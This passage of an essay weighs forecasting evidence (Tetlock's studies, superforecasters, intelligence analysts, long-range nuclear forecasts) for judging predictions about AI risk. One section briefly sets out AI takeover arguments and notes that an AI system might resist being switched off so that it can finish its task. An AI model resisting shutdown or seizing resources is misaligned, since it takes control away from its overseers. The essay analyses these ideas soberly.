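The economist John Cochrane made a different defence in the same exchange, in *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*. He starts from a point close to Quirk's, that most economists study what would happen *if* a government did something, such as raising a tax or a minimum wage. He compares asking an economist about next quarter's unemployment to asking a physicist who studies tornadoes whether it will rain at the weekend. On "if" questions, he thinks a few firm principles do better than a mixture of many approaches. His example is Milton Friedman, who correctly argued in 1968 that continued inflation would lead to stagflation and would not bring unemployment down.

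Friedman's success is one case, chosen after the outcome was known. Gardner and Tetlock doubted the general claim for two reasons. Experts were no better at predicting changes of policy or regime than at predicting the usual consequences of those changes. They also became less accurate as the combinations of events they judged grew more complicated. Neither reason fully answers Cochrane's point, because he claims to know only what follows if a government raises a tax, not whether it will.

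Robin Hanson, another economist in the exchange, proposed a direct test in *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs*. Researchers would collect "if" forecasts and score the ones whose conditions came true. This would take many more forecasts than an ordinary study, and he complained that neither Cochrane nor the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had offered to help. Gardner and Tetlock foresaw arguments over whether a condition had been met, since a forecaster can always say that the government adopted a slightly different policy. Even without such disputes, the test would be incomplete, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy not chosen.

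The Good Judgment Project did ask some conditional questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate another nuclear device if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee did not. Mellers and colleagues found that people who were accurate on one question format tended to be accurate on the others, which is weak evidence against a separate talent for conditional questions. But questions about sanctions lists differ greatly from questions about the textbook effects of a tariff, and Cochrane's claim about those effects is still largely untested.

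### Formal models against area experts

Bueno de Mesquita offers the best evidence that a theory can improve forecasts. He agrees with Tetlock that experts' unaided judgment is poor, and is not surprised, because their training teaches them facts. He asks them only for facts: who wants to influence a decision, what each party wants, how much it cares, how much power it has and how flexible it is. He then uses a model to calculate the likely outcome. The model is based on game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when the results depend on each other's choices. He describes this as gathering information like a fox and analysing it like a hedgehog.

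*Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010), part of a *Critical Review* symposium on Tetlock's book, cites an evaluation by former CIA analyst Stanley Feder that compared a forecasting model with the experts who supplied its data. Both predicted the right direction about 90 percent of the time, but the model got the outcome exactly right about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the experts.

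Tetlock was impressed but not satisfied, because an average of several experts' forecasts often beats most of the individual experts, so a model that beats individuals may do no better than simple averaging. Bueno de Mesquita responded by testing his model on European Union decisions against simple methods, which predicted that the outcome would match the average or median position of the parties, weighted by their influence and interest. The figures below are average errors, as percentages.

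| Decisions | Game theory model | Average position | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with complete data | 8.9 | 11.8 | 29.4 |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 28.2 |

The model did best on the nine decisions that suited it and had no advantage over the average position across all 162. Bueno de Mesquita reasonably explains that the larger sets had no data on flexibility and that most of the decisions involved more cooperation than his model assumes. Still, anyone relying on the model needs to know in advance whether a decision suits it.

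His other test bears on the argument about horizons. He gave the model data from 1980 on about a hundred countries and had it predict how democratic each would be in every year to 2008. On a 100-point scale, predicting "no change" was more accurate in the 1980s, with an average error of 8 points against the model's 16. From 2001 to 2008 the model was more accurate, with an error of 19 points against 29. Both had become less accurate, but "no change" got worse faster because more countries had changed. A theory's advantage over a simple rule can therefore grow over longer horizons even while its accuracy falls. A large caveat is that he published this version of the model in 2009, when everybody knew that the Soviet bloc had collapsed. He used no data from after 1980, but he could have designed the model with that history in mind.

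He can also point to hundreds of forecasts that he and others published before the outcomes were known, and to a 2003 contest run by a US defence agency, in which he says his method beat about five other quantitative ones. Hanson replied that the rivals were probably all hedgehog methods too. Even on the most generous reading, these results support a written-down model with its own track record, and give little support to a theorist who goes straight from a theory to a probability in his head.

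### Did the finding hold up?

The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, tested the fox–hedgehog scale again. Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 of the project's volunteers over two years and 199 questions. They measured open-mindedness by the fox–hedgehog scale, need for closure, and "actively open-minded thinking", the tendency to weigh evidence without favouring one's own side.

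Of the thinking-style measures, only actively open-minded thinking predicted accuracy to a statistically significant degree, and the correlation was weak, at 0.10. Need for closure and the fox–hedgehog scale did not predict it significantly. Accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on a test of abstract reasoning (0.23) and on tests of political knowledge (about 0.2).

A correlation of 0.10 is weak. If open-mindedness and accuracy both follow a bell curve, the more open-minded of any two of these forecasters picked at random will be more accurate about 53 percent of the time.

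The scale is also unclear. Mellers and colleagues describe it as a single question with answers from 1 to 5, and conclude from an average of 3.82 that their forecasters leaned slightly towards the hedgehog. But the reported scores run as high as 6 and closely match the seven-point scale on the project's feedback sheet, where 3.82 is slightly on the fox's side.

The new result doesn't refute the old one. Tetlock's experts were professionals with theories to defend, and the hedgehogs among them did worst on questions about events several years ahead. The volunteers answered questions that stayed open for 109 days on average and saw their own scores as they went, which may have discouraged them from relying on grand theories. They were also unusually open-minded to begin with, averaging 5.9 out of 7, and a trait that varies little within a group can't explain much of the difference in accuracy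 between its members. Still, the fox–hedgehog scale predicted accuracy in one large study but not in the next, so it is a weak basis for judging any particular speaker.

### Single-mechanism arguments about AI

Both sides of the dispute over AI risk include people who reason from a single mechanism. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers cannot choose precisely what an AI system will end up wanting. They conclude that a system much more capable than people, with goals even somewhat different from human ones, would take the resources it needed, and people would not survive. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed such fears. They argued that animals want to survive and dominate because natural selection made them so, but that AI systems did not evolve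 that way and would have this urge only if people built it in.

Anyone who dismisses Yudkowsky and Soares as hedgehogs therefore has to be just as suspicious of Zador and LeCun. The label may be wrong for both pairs, since Tetlock measured thinking style with a questionnaire and a fox can also make a simple argument.

If all four were hedgehogs, Tetlock's results would be a reason to put less weight on any extreme probability they gave, whether of doom or of safety. It would also be fair to ask what evidence had ever made them less confident, and by how much. But the results would not show that any step in either argument is false. A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares could try to show that training gives AI systems goals close enough to human ones, or that people would get several chances to correct a mistake. Against Zador and LeCun, a critic could point out that a system with no evolved urges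 might still resist being switched off because it can't finish its task once it is off. The two sides disagree about whether a machine needs an instinct for power to seek it, and experiments on AI systems can provide evidence on that question whatever the thinking style of the person asking it.

Cochrane's defence of "if" forecasts doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's case, though they state it as one. He trusts economists on taxes and tariffs because governments have tried both many times. Nobody has yet built a machine of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and their theory has no comparable record. Zador and LeCun's claims about how such a machine would behave have no such record either.

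Listeners who rely on foxes instead may hear probabilities that are too high because the foxes have imagined many futures in detail. Tetlock had experts imagine how the future might unfold, hoping to make hedgehogs less certain. LeCompte reports that the exercise made each imagined future seem likelier, especially to foxes and especially when it involved change, until the probabilities of the alternatives added up to well over 100 percent. The limited evidence suggests that the exercise made forecasts less accurate. A fox who has spent a month working through different ways of losing control of AI may have been thinking as Tetlock's results seem to recommend, and may still overestimate the probability.

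## Specialists against trained generalists in later forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's experts did worse on average than simple extrapolation, but they worked alone and without training. In 2011 the intelligence research agency IARPA started a four-year programme to find out how accurate political forecasts could become under better conditions. Five university teams recruited their own forecasters and competed on questions that IARPA chose. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year by a wide margin.

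The project's volunteers were generalists, and its best ones became known as superforecasters. The evidence supports only a weaker version of the common claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. The full claim, if true, would be a good reason to treat proven forecasters, instead of specialists, as authorities on the future.

### Short questions, answered many times

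The volunteers answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012 and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt within about two months. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) counts over 500 such events and more than a million forecasts. The volunteers were amateurs in that forecasting politics wasn't their job, but all had university degrees, and in the first two years nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training.

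Questions in those two years stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 109. Volunteers could revise a forecast until the question closed, and the researchers averaged each person's daily Brier scores. The effective forecasting horizon was therefore shorter than the time a question stayed open. On a 109-day question, the average day is only about 55 days from the end. Someone who began with a poor guess and corrected it as news came in could still finish with a decent score.

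The average volunteer beat equal odds, with a Brier score 43 percent lower, according to figures from Mellers and colleagues. Tetlock's experts had struggled to beat equal odds, but some of their questions were about events five years ahead, so the contrast doesn't show that the volunteers were better judges.

### Where the accuracy came from

Each year the project labeled its top 2 percent of forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them in elite teams. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists law, pharmacy, photography and mathematics among their fields. None was an expert in all the tournament's topics, which were too varied for anyone to master.

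Picking the top 2 percent selects for luck as well as skill, and forecasters who were merely lucky should do worse the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row. Working in elite teams may have helped them, so this result doesn't isolate talent. In a cleaner test, Mellers and colleagues excluded those teams, took the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and followed them through the other 174. The gap between the groups averaged a little over half a standard deviation. Forecasters therefore do differ in skill at these questions, and a fairly short record can reveal it.

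The researchers randomly assigned training and teamwork to measure their effects. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Teams of about fifteen shared articles and argued online. Accuracy correlated with training at 0.17 and with teamwork at 0.30, and Medical Xpress (2015) reported a gain of about 10 percent from teams. A later paper in *Psychological Science*, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, re-examines these gains and points to uncontrolled differences in method. For example, volunteers chose which questions to answer and when to update their forecasts, so a better score does not necessarily mean better foresight.

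The 2019 chapter gives average Brier scores of 0.189 for untrained individuals, 0.136 for trained teams and 0.093 for superforecasters. Trained teams scored 0.053 lower than untrained individuals, and superforecasters, who were selected for elite teams, scored a further 0.043 lower.

The project made another large gain by pooling forecasts. It turned each probability into odds (o), took the geometric mean of the *n* forecasters' odds, and raised the result to a power, *a*:

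pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(a/n)

Suppose three people say 60, 70 and 80 percent, or odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4. If *a* is 1, the pooled forecast is 71 percent. If *a* is 2, it is 85 percent. The method raises the forecast because each person hedges for what they don't know, while the group as a whole knows more than any member. The project estimated *a* from data and gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. The method beat a plain average of forecasts from a control group by as much as 60 percent.

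### The claim about classified information

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. Members of the project later repeated the figure in academic work, including the 2017 paper and the 2019 chapter, citing a comparison by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues.

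Goldstein's team compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of analysts on 139 questions from 2013–14. The analysts had used an internal prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The analysts' market had a Brier score of 0.23 and the project's best method had 0.15, an improvement of 34.7 percent.

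In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed every study they could find on the subject. They pointed out that Goldstein's team had compared forecasts pooled in different ways. The analysts' forecast was a market price, while the volunteers' came from an algorithm that weighted people by past accuracy and other factors and pushed the result towards 0 or 1. The project also ran its own prediction market, which allows a fairer comparison. Leech and Yagudin report the result in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the Institute for Progress.

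| How the project pooled its volunteers' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Plain average | Notably worse |

The volunteers behind these results came from much the same group, so the method of combining forecasts seems to explain much of the famous gap, though perhaps not all of it. The small payments to volunteers may also have contributed, and analysts may have trusted secret information too much because it was secret. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found the project's markets and its team-based polls statistically tied, so markets don't always do worse than other methods. But a market on a classified network has few traders, which makes its prices less reliable. Leech and Yagudin knew of no study that had run the obvious experiment of using the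 better algorithm to combine the analysts' own forecasts.

Goldstein's team did not test superforecasters separately, and the winning algorithm also drew on ordinary volunteers. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, concede that no data show whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. As indirect evidence, they point out that a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the algorithm the following year. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so his figure can't have come from the finished comparison.

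It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting within their specialties. Christian Ruhl, replying to the review, observed that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The psychologist David Mandel notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) that the market's users were a small, self-selected group who may have been better forecasters than their colleagues.

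It is still surprising that educated volunteers with an internet connection roughly matched professionals with access to classified information. They won't do so on every question. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Users of the forecasting site Metaculus didn't put it above 50 percent until mid-February 2022, according to the Institute for Progress article. The useful evidence in this case may have been secret, though one case can't settle the general question.

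### Specialists on their own subjects

Intelligence analysts have also done well when researchers scored their ordinary work. Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Both calibration and discrimination were very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. When analysts erred, they were mostly underconfident, the reverse of what Tetlock had found in his experts. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, call the result surprising. One possible reason is that analysts' reports are reviewed, and being certain but wrong may damage a career. The study shows that specialists can be accurate, but not that they were better than generalists, because the forecasts covered subjects from the analysts' own work and nobody asked outsiders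 the same questions.

In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople to predict four quantities describing the impact of COVID-19 by the end of the year. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), they report that the experts were more accurate and better calibrated than the laypeople, including the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test. For each quantity, participants also gave a range that was meant to have a 75 percent chance of containing the true value. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8 of the four true values, whereas well-calibrated ranges would have contained three on average.

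In April 2020, the experts were overconfident, but they also underestimated how bad the pandemic would be. Their overconfidence therefore didn't lead to the exaggerated alarm that critics of AI warnings often expect from overconfident experts.

Recchia and his colleagues compared experts with the public, who are easier to beat than practiced forecasters. Leech and Yagudin report that Metaculus users overall beat a panel of experts at predicting American cases and deaths. They also describe a project by the forecasting company Hypermind, in which experienced forecasters were 3 percent more accurate than the average expert on 217 questions about infectious disease. Experts who were also experienced forecasters did best. This appears to be the unpublished study that their 2022 review identified as the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. All the experts in it had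 chosen to take part in forecasting, so 3 percent may understate the usual difference.

Social scientists did worse in the two tournaments reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann et al., 2023). Teams received past data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias in the United States, and forecast each month of the following year. The first tournament had 86 teams and the second, six months later, had 120. On average, the teams were no more accurate than the pooled guesses of 802 members of the public, or than simple rules such as using the historical mean or extending a straight line. Subject expertise still seems to have helped, since teams that had it were more accurate than other teams. Teams that used simpler models were also more accurate.

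These results don't fit a general rule that specialists forecast badly. The Canadian analysts regularly practised forecasting, while most academics have little reason to make forecasts. The Hypermind result also suggests that experts can learn what the superforecasters know. After their review, Leech and Yagudin gave only a one in three chance that people with subject expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly could match the best forecasters. They gave a 40 percent chance that expertise significantly improves forecasts about machine learning, in which case it would be better to look for AI researchers who enjoy forecasting than for generalists.

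### Machines with a record

Newer tests compare superforecasters with AI systems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system built on language models that searches for news, makes several forecasts of each event and statistically corrects the models' biases. Its developers report that it matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test of AI forecasting. On a harder set of questions from active prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market price, but averaging its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone.

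Good Judgment, which has an obvious interest in the result, replies in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that superforecasters still lead the overall table. On questions taken from prediction markets, it puts their score at 0.40 and the nearest AI system's at 0.59, where lower is better. It adds that the questions settled so far are mostly short-range and rich in data, while the longer-range questions are still open. This is a fair objection to claims about AI forecasting, but it also applies to superforecasters. If a good record over a few months gave forecasters authority on the next fifty years, an AI system that matched the record would have the same authority, and few people would accept its probability of human extinction on that basis.

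### From months to decades

Suppose a superforecaster says there is a 1 percent chance that people will lose control of AI within thirty years. Her record is good evidence that she handles probabilities sensibly and doesn't cling to a favourite theory. Some of this skill probably carries over to longer-term questions. Mellers and colleagues found that people who forecast accurately on short-term questions tended to do so on the longest ones too, though the longest ran for only a little over a year.

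Part of what made her accurate was updating her forecasts often, which is no help yet. According to the 2019 chapter, how often people updated was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. Over thirty years she may revise her 1 percent many times and end up close to the truth. But a government deciding now has only her first forecast, and the tournament gives little evidence about how accurate first forecasts are on questions that span decades.

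Superforecasters' skill with small probabilities is also largely untested. They make finer distinctions than other people. When researchers rounded their forecasts to seven equal categories, the average error grew by 10.4 percent, against 0.5 percent for untrained individuals. This shows that they can tell perhaps a dozen levels of probability apart. Telling one in a thousand from one in ten thousand is much harder, and finding out whether anyone can do it would take thousands of questions about rare events.

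Pooling several superforecasters' estimates makes the problem worse. If everyone in a group says 5 percent, the formula above gives 5 percent when *a* is 1 and about 0.3 percent when *a* is 2, an almost twentyfold difference. In a tournament, researchers can choose between these values by checking which would have given more accurate forecasts on past questions, but they can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened.

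None of this makes the specialist's estimate any better supported, since Hinton and Christiano have no scored record on such questions either. They could build one by forecasting nearer-term questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do by next summer. A specialist who forecast those well would have both knowledge and demonstrated judgment, the combination that did best in the Hypermind project. Superforecasters have also answered questions about AI progress and extinction, and those answers need to be checked separately.

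A small advantage for generalists over a few months does not show who will do better over decades. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead and found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.

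## Expert forecasts checked after 10 and 25 years

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner saw no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics well ten years ahead, apart from statements too obvious to be useful and the lucky hits expected when many people make many forecasts. Tetlock and a co-author set a shorter limit in a magazine article quoted in Farnam Street's *the truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, writing that at five years most experts do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps." They still urged people to put numbers on long-range forecasts and to wait, for decades if necessary, to score them.

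The evidence for this pessimism was thin. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that Tetlock's 2005 book compared forecasts one or two years ahead with forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. Accuracy was lower for the longer forecasts, but by less than the essay's author had expected after hearing the claim repeated. The Good Judgment Project's questions had even shorter horizons. Within that range, skill could offset some of the difficulty of forecasting further ahead. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers predicting less far ahead.

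In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a few experts about events up to 25 years away, and by 2022 he could score their answers. He and his colleagues published the results in 2023 as a test between two views. Radical sceptics think political forecasting is futile beyond a few years, while moderate "meliorists" expect some subjects to be predictable and others not.

### The questions and the people who answered them

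The long-range questions were a sideline in Tetlock's twenty-year study. Hardly anyone expected to find skill at 25 years, so he asked these questions only when he had the chance. He put them to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if it came with at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes. A change counted if a region broke away and won recognition from at least one state, or if two states redrew their border by force or negotiation.

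Tetlock wanted topics that change, but slowly. He left out countries like Fiji, which would have made the test too easy, and included only those with some plausible route to a nuclear weapon, such as Brazil and Sweden, which had both abandoned weapons programmes.

His test of expertise was crude. In 1988, he counted people as proliferation specialists if they agreed that they had spent a good portion of their career on nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation, and four of the 13 did. In 1997, participants rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 and were told to choose 4 or 5 only if they had written articles or analyses on the subject. Eleven of the 34 qualified as specialists on proliferation and nine on borders, and the same person could qualify on both. He counted everyone else as a generalist, though the generalists were highly educated and followed world politics. All participants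 spent about a minute per country.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both survey years, so the three countries accounted for five events across 42 nuclear questions, or 12 percent over 25 years. Borders changed in nine of the 40 border questions (23 percent). These changes included the break-up of Sudan and Russia's seizures of land from Georgia and Ukraine.

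Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One is "no change". The other, the frequency rule, gives every country the same probability, equal to how often the event happened over that period, so it had the benefit of hindsight. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and horizon | Events that happened | "No change" | Frequency rule | Generalists | Specialists |
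|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 across all horizons and the generalists 0.057. On borders, the specialists had no edge, scoring 0.097 to the generalists' 0.092, a gap that chance could easily produce. The border specialists knew enough about their subject to beat both rules, but so did the generalists.

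Tetlock and his colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they study, because alarm makes a field look important. The proliferation specialists did so less than anyone else. When they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists. By contrast, Little found in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* that experts were highly pessimistic about 69 possible bad events. Those forecasts were collected by Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy. Whether specialists exaggerate danger seems to depend on the field, so a critic who accuses AI researchers of it would need evidence about them in particular.

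### How fast accuracy fell

Every group's Brier scores worsened as forecasts looked further ahead, but some of that would happen even if forecasters lost no skill, because more events happen over 25 years than over five. The frequency rule does not distinguish between countries, so it has no skill to lose, yet its score on nuclear weapons worsened from 0.02 to 0.10.

A measure called the area under the curve avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that went on to test a weapon is higher than a randomly chosen forecast about a country that didn't, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that proliferation specialists went from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while generalists went from 0.93 to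 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

Longer horizons therefore reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The proliferation specialists could tell likely cases from unlikely ones almost as well at 25 years as at five, and their lead over the generalists grew. On borders, everyone's lead over the frequency rule shrank, to only 0.15 to 0.17 by 25 years. Even there, an area of 0.75 is well above guessing. *Superforecasting* was too pessimistic about questions like these, and sceptics can't assume that accuracy always collapses over decades.

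### Why specialists knew more about bombs than borders

In *What is predictable?* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that specialists' advantage over generalists depends on "causal regularity", meaning how consistently the same causes lead to the same result. Tetlock and colleagues largely accept this explanation. If the causes are very regular, generalists see the pattern too and specialists have no advantage. If they are very irregular, nobody can forecast well. Specialists have an edge in between, where a pattern exists but takes study to find.

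Nuclear proliferation fits the middle case. To build a nuclear weapon, a country needs certain materials, engineering and money, and leaders who want the weapon more than they fear the consequences. Borders change for many local reasons. A scholar of Quebec separatism has no special knowledge of the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and hardly anyone studies all the disputes on Tetlock's list.

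Regularity can even make the distant future easier to forecast than the near one. Treisman gives an example from his research on how economic development leads to democracy. Economic growth is a poor predictor of whether a dictator will fall next year, but a better one over decades.

The idea's obvious weakness is that Treisman applied it after the results were in. It's easy to call proliferation regular once specialists have forecast it well. Testing the idea would require rating subjects for regularity before scoring the forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues propose something close to this for a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049. They would give generalists a checklist of the conditions for building a nuclear bomb and see whether they then forecast as well as specialists. They expect checklists to help much less with forecasts about borders.

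Tetlock and his colleagues think that a checklist of four questions might reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence threatened, whether allies and treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or bribes could stop it. One specialist reasoned along these lines in notes from 1997, worrying about South Asia and North Korea, where "international sanctions are no match for nationalist passions", but thinking that Israel and the United States would make things hard for Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

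Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, puts more weight on technical knowledge. A newspaper reader who follows Iran's nuclear programme is likely to miss or misread important details and tends to think a bomb is easier to build than it is. Border disputes don't demand that kind of knowledge. This difference would explain the generalists' false alarms and why a well-read outsider can match specialists on so much of politics.

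Etel Solingen, a political scientist who has long argued against neorealism, has a more specific explanation. In *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?* (2024), she suggests that the generalists in Tetlock's study were thinking like neorealists. Neorealism holds that states arm themselves against powerful neighbours because no higher authority protects them, so a neorealist expects nuclear weapons to spread to any state with dangerous neighbours and the means to build them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 25 or more nuclear powers, but sixty years later there were nine. Solingen thinks the specialists also considered what holds states back, such as domestic politics and sanctions.

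Tetlock and colleagues checked her suggestion against the average 25-year forecasts. The eight countries from Iran to Taiwan in the table are the non-nuclear states that a neorealist would have worried about most.

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Tested a weapon by 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
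| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Germany | 6% | 5% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| South Korea | 5% | 10% | No |
| Egypt | 4% | 8% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |
| Twelve others | 4% | 8% | No |

The generalists gave higher probabilities than the specialists for six of the eight countries where neorealism predicts special danger, which Tetlock and his colleagues take as support for Solingen. But the generalists also gave higher probabilities for the other twelve countries, and the average gap was about four percentage points in both groups. If neorealism had misled them, the gap should have been larger for the eight. The generalists' weaker knowledge of each country explains the numbers at least as well, because it would lead them to give lower probabilities than the specialists for countries that later got the bomb and higher ones for countries that didn't.

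### How much the result can bear

At most fifteen proliferation specialists took part, and only four of them were asked about India. The small number of specialists matters more because all the events they judged came from three countries. Pakistan tested its weapons in response to India's tests, so the two countries' tests are hardly separate events. India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and the question in 1988 was whether it would openly become a nuclear power.

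The only event within five years of a forecast was Pakistan's nuclear tests, which followed the 1997 forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues say that a government acting whenever the specialists' five-year probability reached 30 percent would have caught 82 percent of cases, with false alarms in 4 percent of the rest. The 82 percent must be nine of eleven specialists, all judging Pakistan. The statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is because they treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent, though most of the countries appear six times and each has only one history.

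Sceptics can also say that the questions were too easy. Tetlock and his colleagues answer that the specialists still beat the generalists when scored on only the three countries that tested weapons, on those three plus Iran, or on a wider group that included Iraq, Syria and Libya. The first check is weak, because anyone who gives high probabilities scores well when every event on the list happened. Adding Iran makes it a better test, because the specialists gave Iran a higher probability than the generalists did and were wrong, yet they still scored better overall. But Tetlock and his colleagues admit that if every question had been as hard as the one on Iran, the specialists' expertise would have been worth almost nothing.

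The choice of subjects is a bigger limit. Tetlock and colleagues picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right, and they describe the result as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history". The study shows that specialists can sometimes forecast well 25 years ahead, but not how often, because nobody has drawn a fair sample of the questions people care about or knows how to define one.

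To judge how far the result should move a sceptic, the researchers imagine a bet made in advance. The usual measure is the effect size, the average gap between the two groups' scores divided by how much that gap varied from question to question. For proliferation it was 0.40. A sceptic might have expected an effect of zero, give or take 0.1, and a meliorist 0.2, give or take 0.15. The actual figure would then be four standard deviations from the sceptic's guess and only 1.3 from the meliorist's. But no sceptic made that bet, and one who had could answer that the effect for border specialists was near zero, as he expected.

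The study's coarse answer scale is a problem for anyone interested in disasters. The instructions were to round down to zero any probability nearer to zero than to 0.1. As a result, 65 percent of answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but a zero could mean 4 percent or one in a million.

Poast objects to yes-or-no questions altogether, arguing that a good theory predicts what will happen under given conditions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that European powers would return to violent rivalry if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and the western and central European powers stayed at peace. Poast calls the forecast "actually quite accurate", but its condition never came true, so nobody knows whether it was. A forecaster could use the same argument to defend any number of long-range warnings.

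### Adding up risk over time

A small yearly risk grows large over a long enough period, and forecasters have to allow for this. If the chance of an event is *f* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent each year, the chance of getting through a hundred years without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or 36.6 percent. The chance of at least one war in the century is therefore 63.4 percent. Adding up the yearly risks gives 100 percent, which is too high, while an estimate of "about 1 percent" whatever the period is much too low.

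Tetlock and colleagues used each person's five-year forecasts on nuclear weapons and borders to calculate what their 10- and 25-year forecasts should have been. A 10 percent chance over five years implies 19 percent over ten and 41 percent over 25. The actual forecasts differed from these calculated values by an average of 8 percentage points, and from the totals given by simply adding up the five-year chances by 10. People therefore raised their estimates for longer periods roughly as they should have, but most of those who started at 10 percent or more raised them too little, apparently because they stayed close to their first number. The proliferation specialists came closest to the calculated values and were also the most accurate.

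A forecast that falls short of the formula isn't always mistaken. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year, but a forecaster may have good reason to think that a country is most dangerous in the next five years and will calm down later. Rounding also makes the test less precise. A person who privately thought the risk was 4 percent over five years had to answer zero, yet 4 percent every five years compounds to 18 percent over 25 years. Most forecasts began at zero, and Tetlock and his colleagues set those aside.

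### The nuclear war that didn't happen

In 1997 Tetlock also asked the 34 forecasters how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Their average answers appear below, beside the figures given by compounding each group's ten-year answer.

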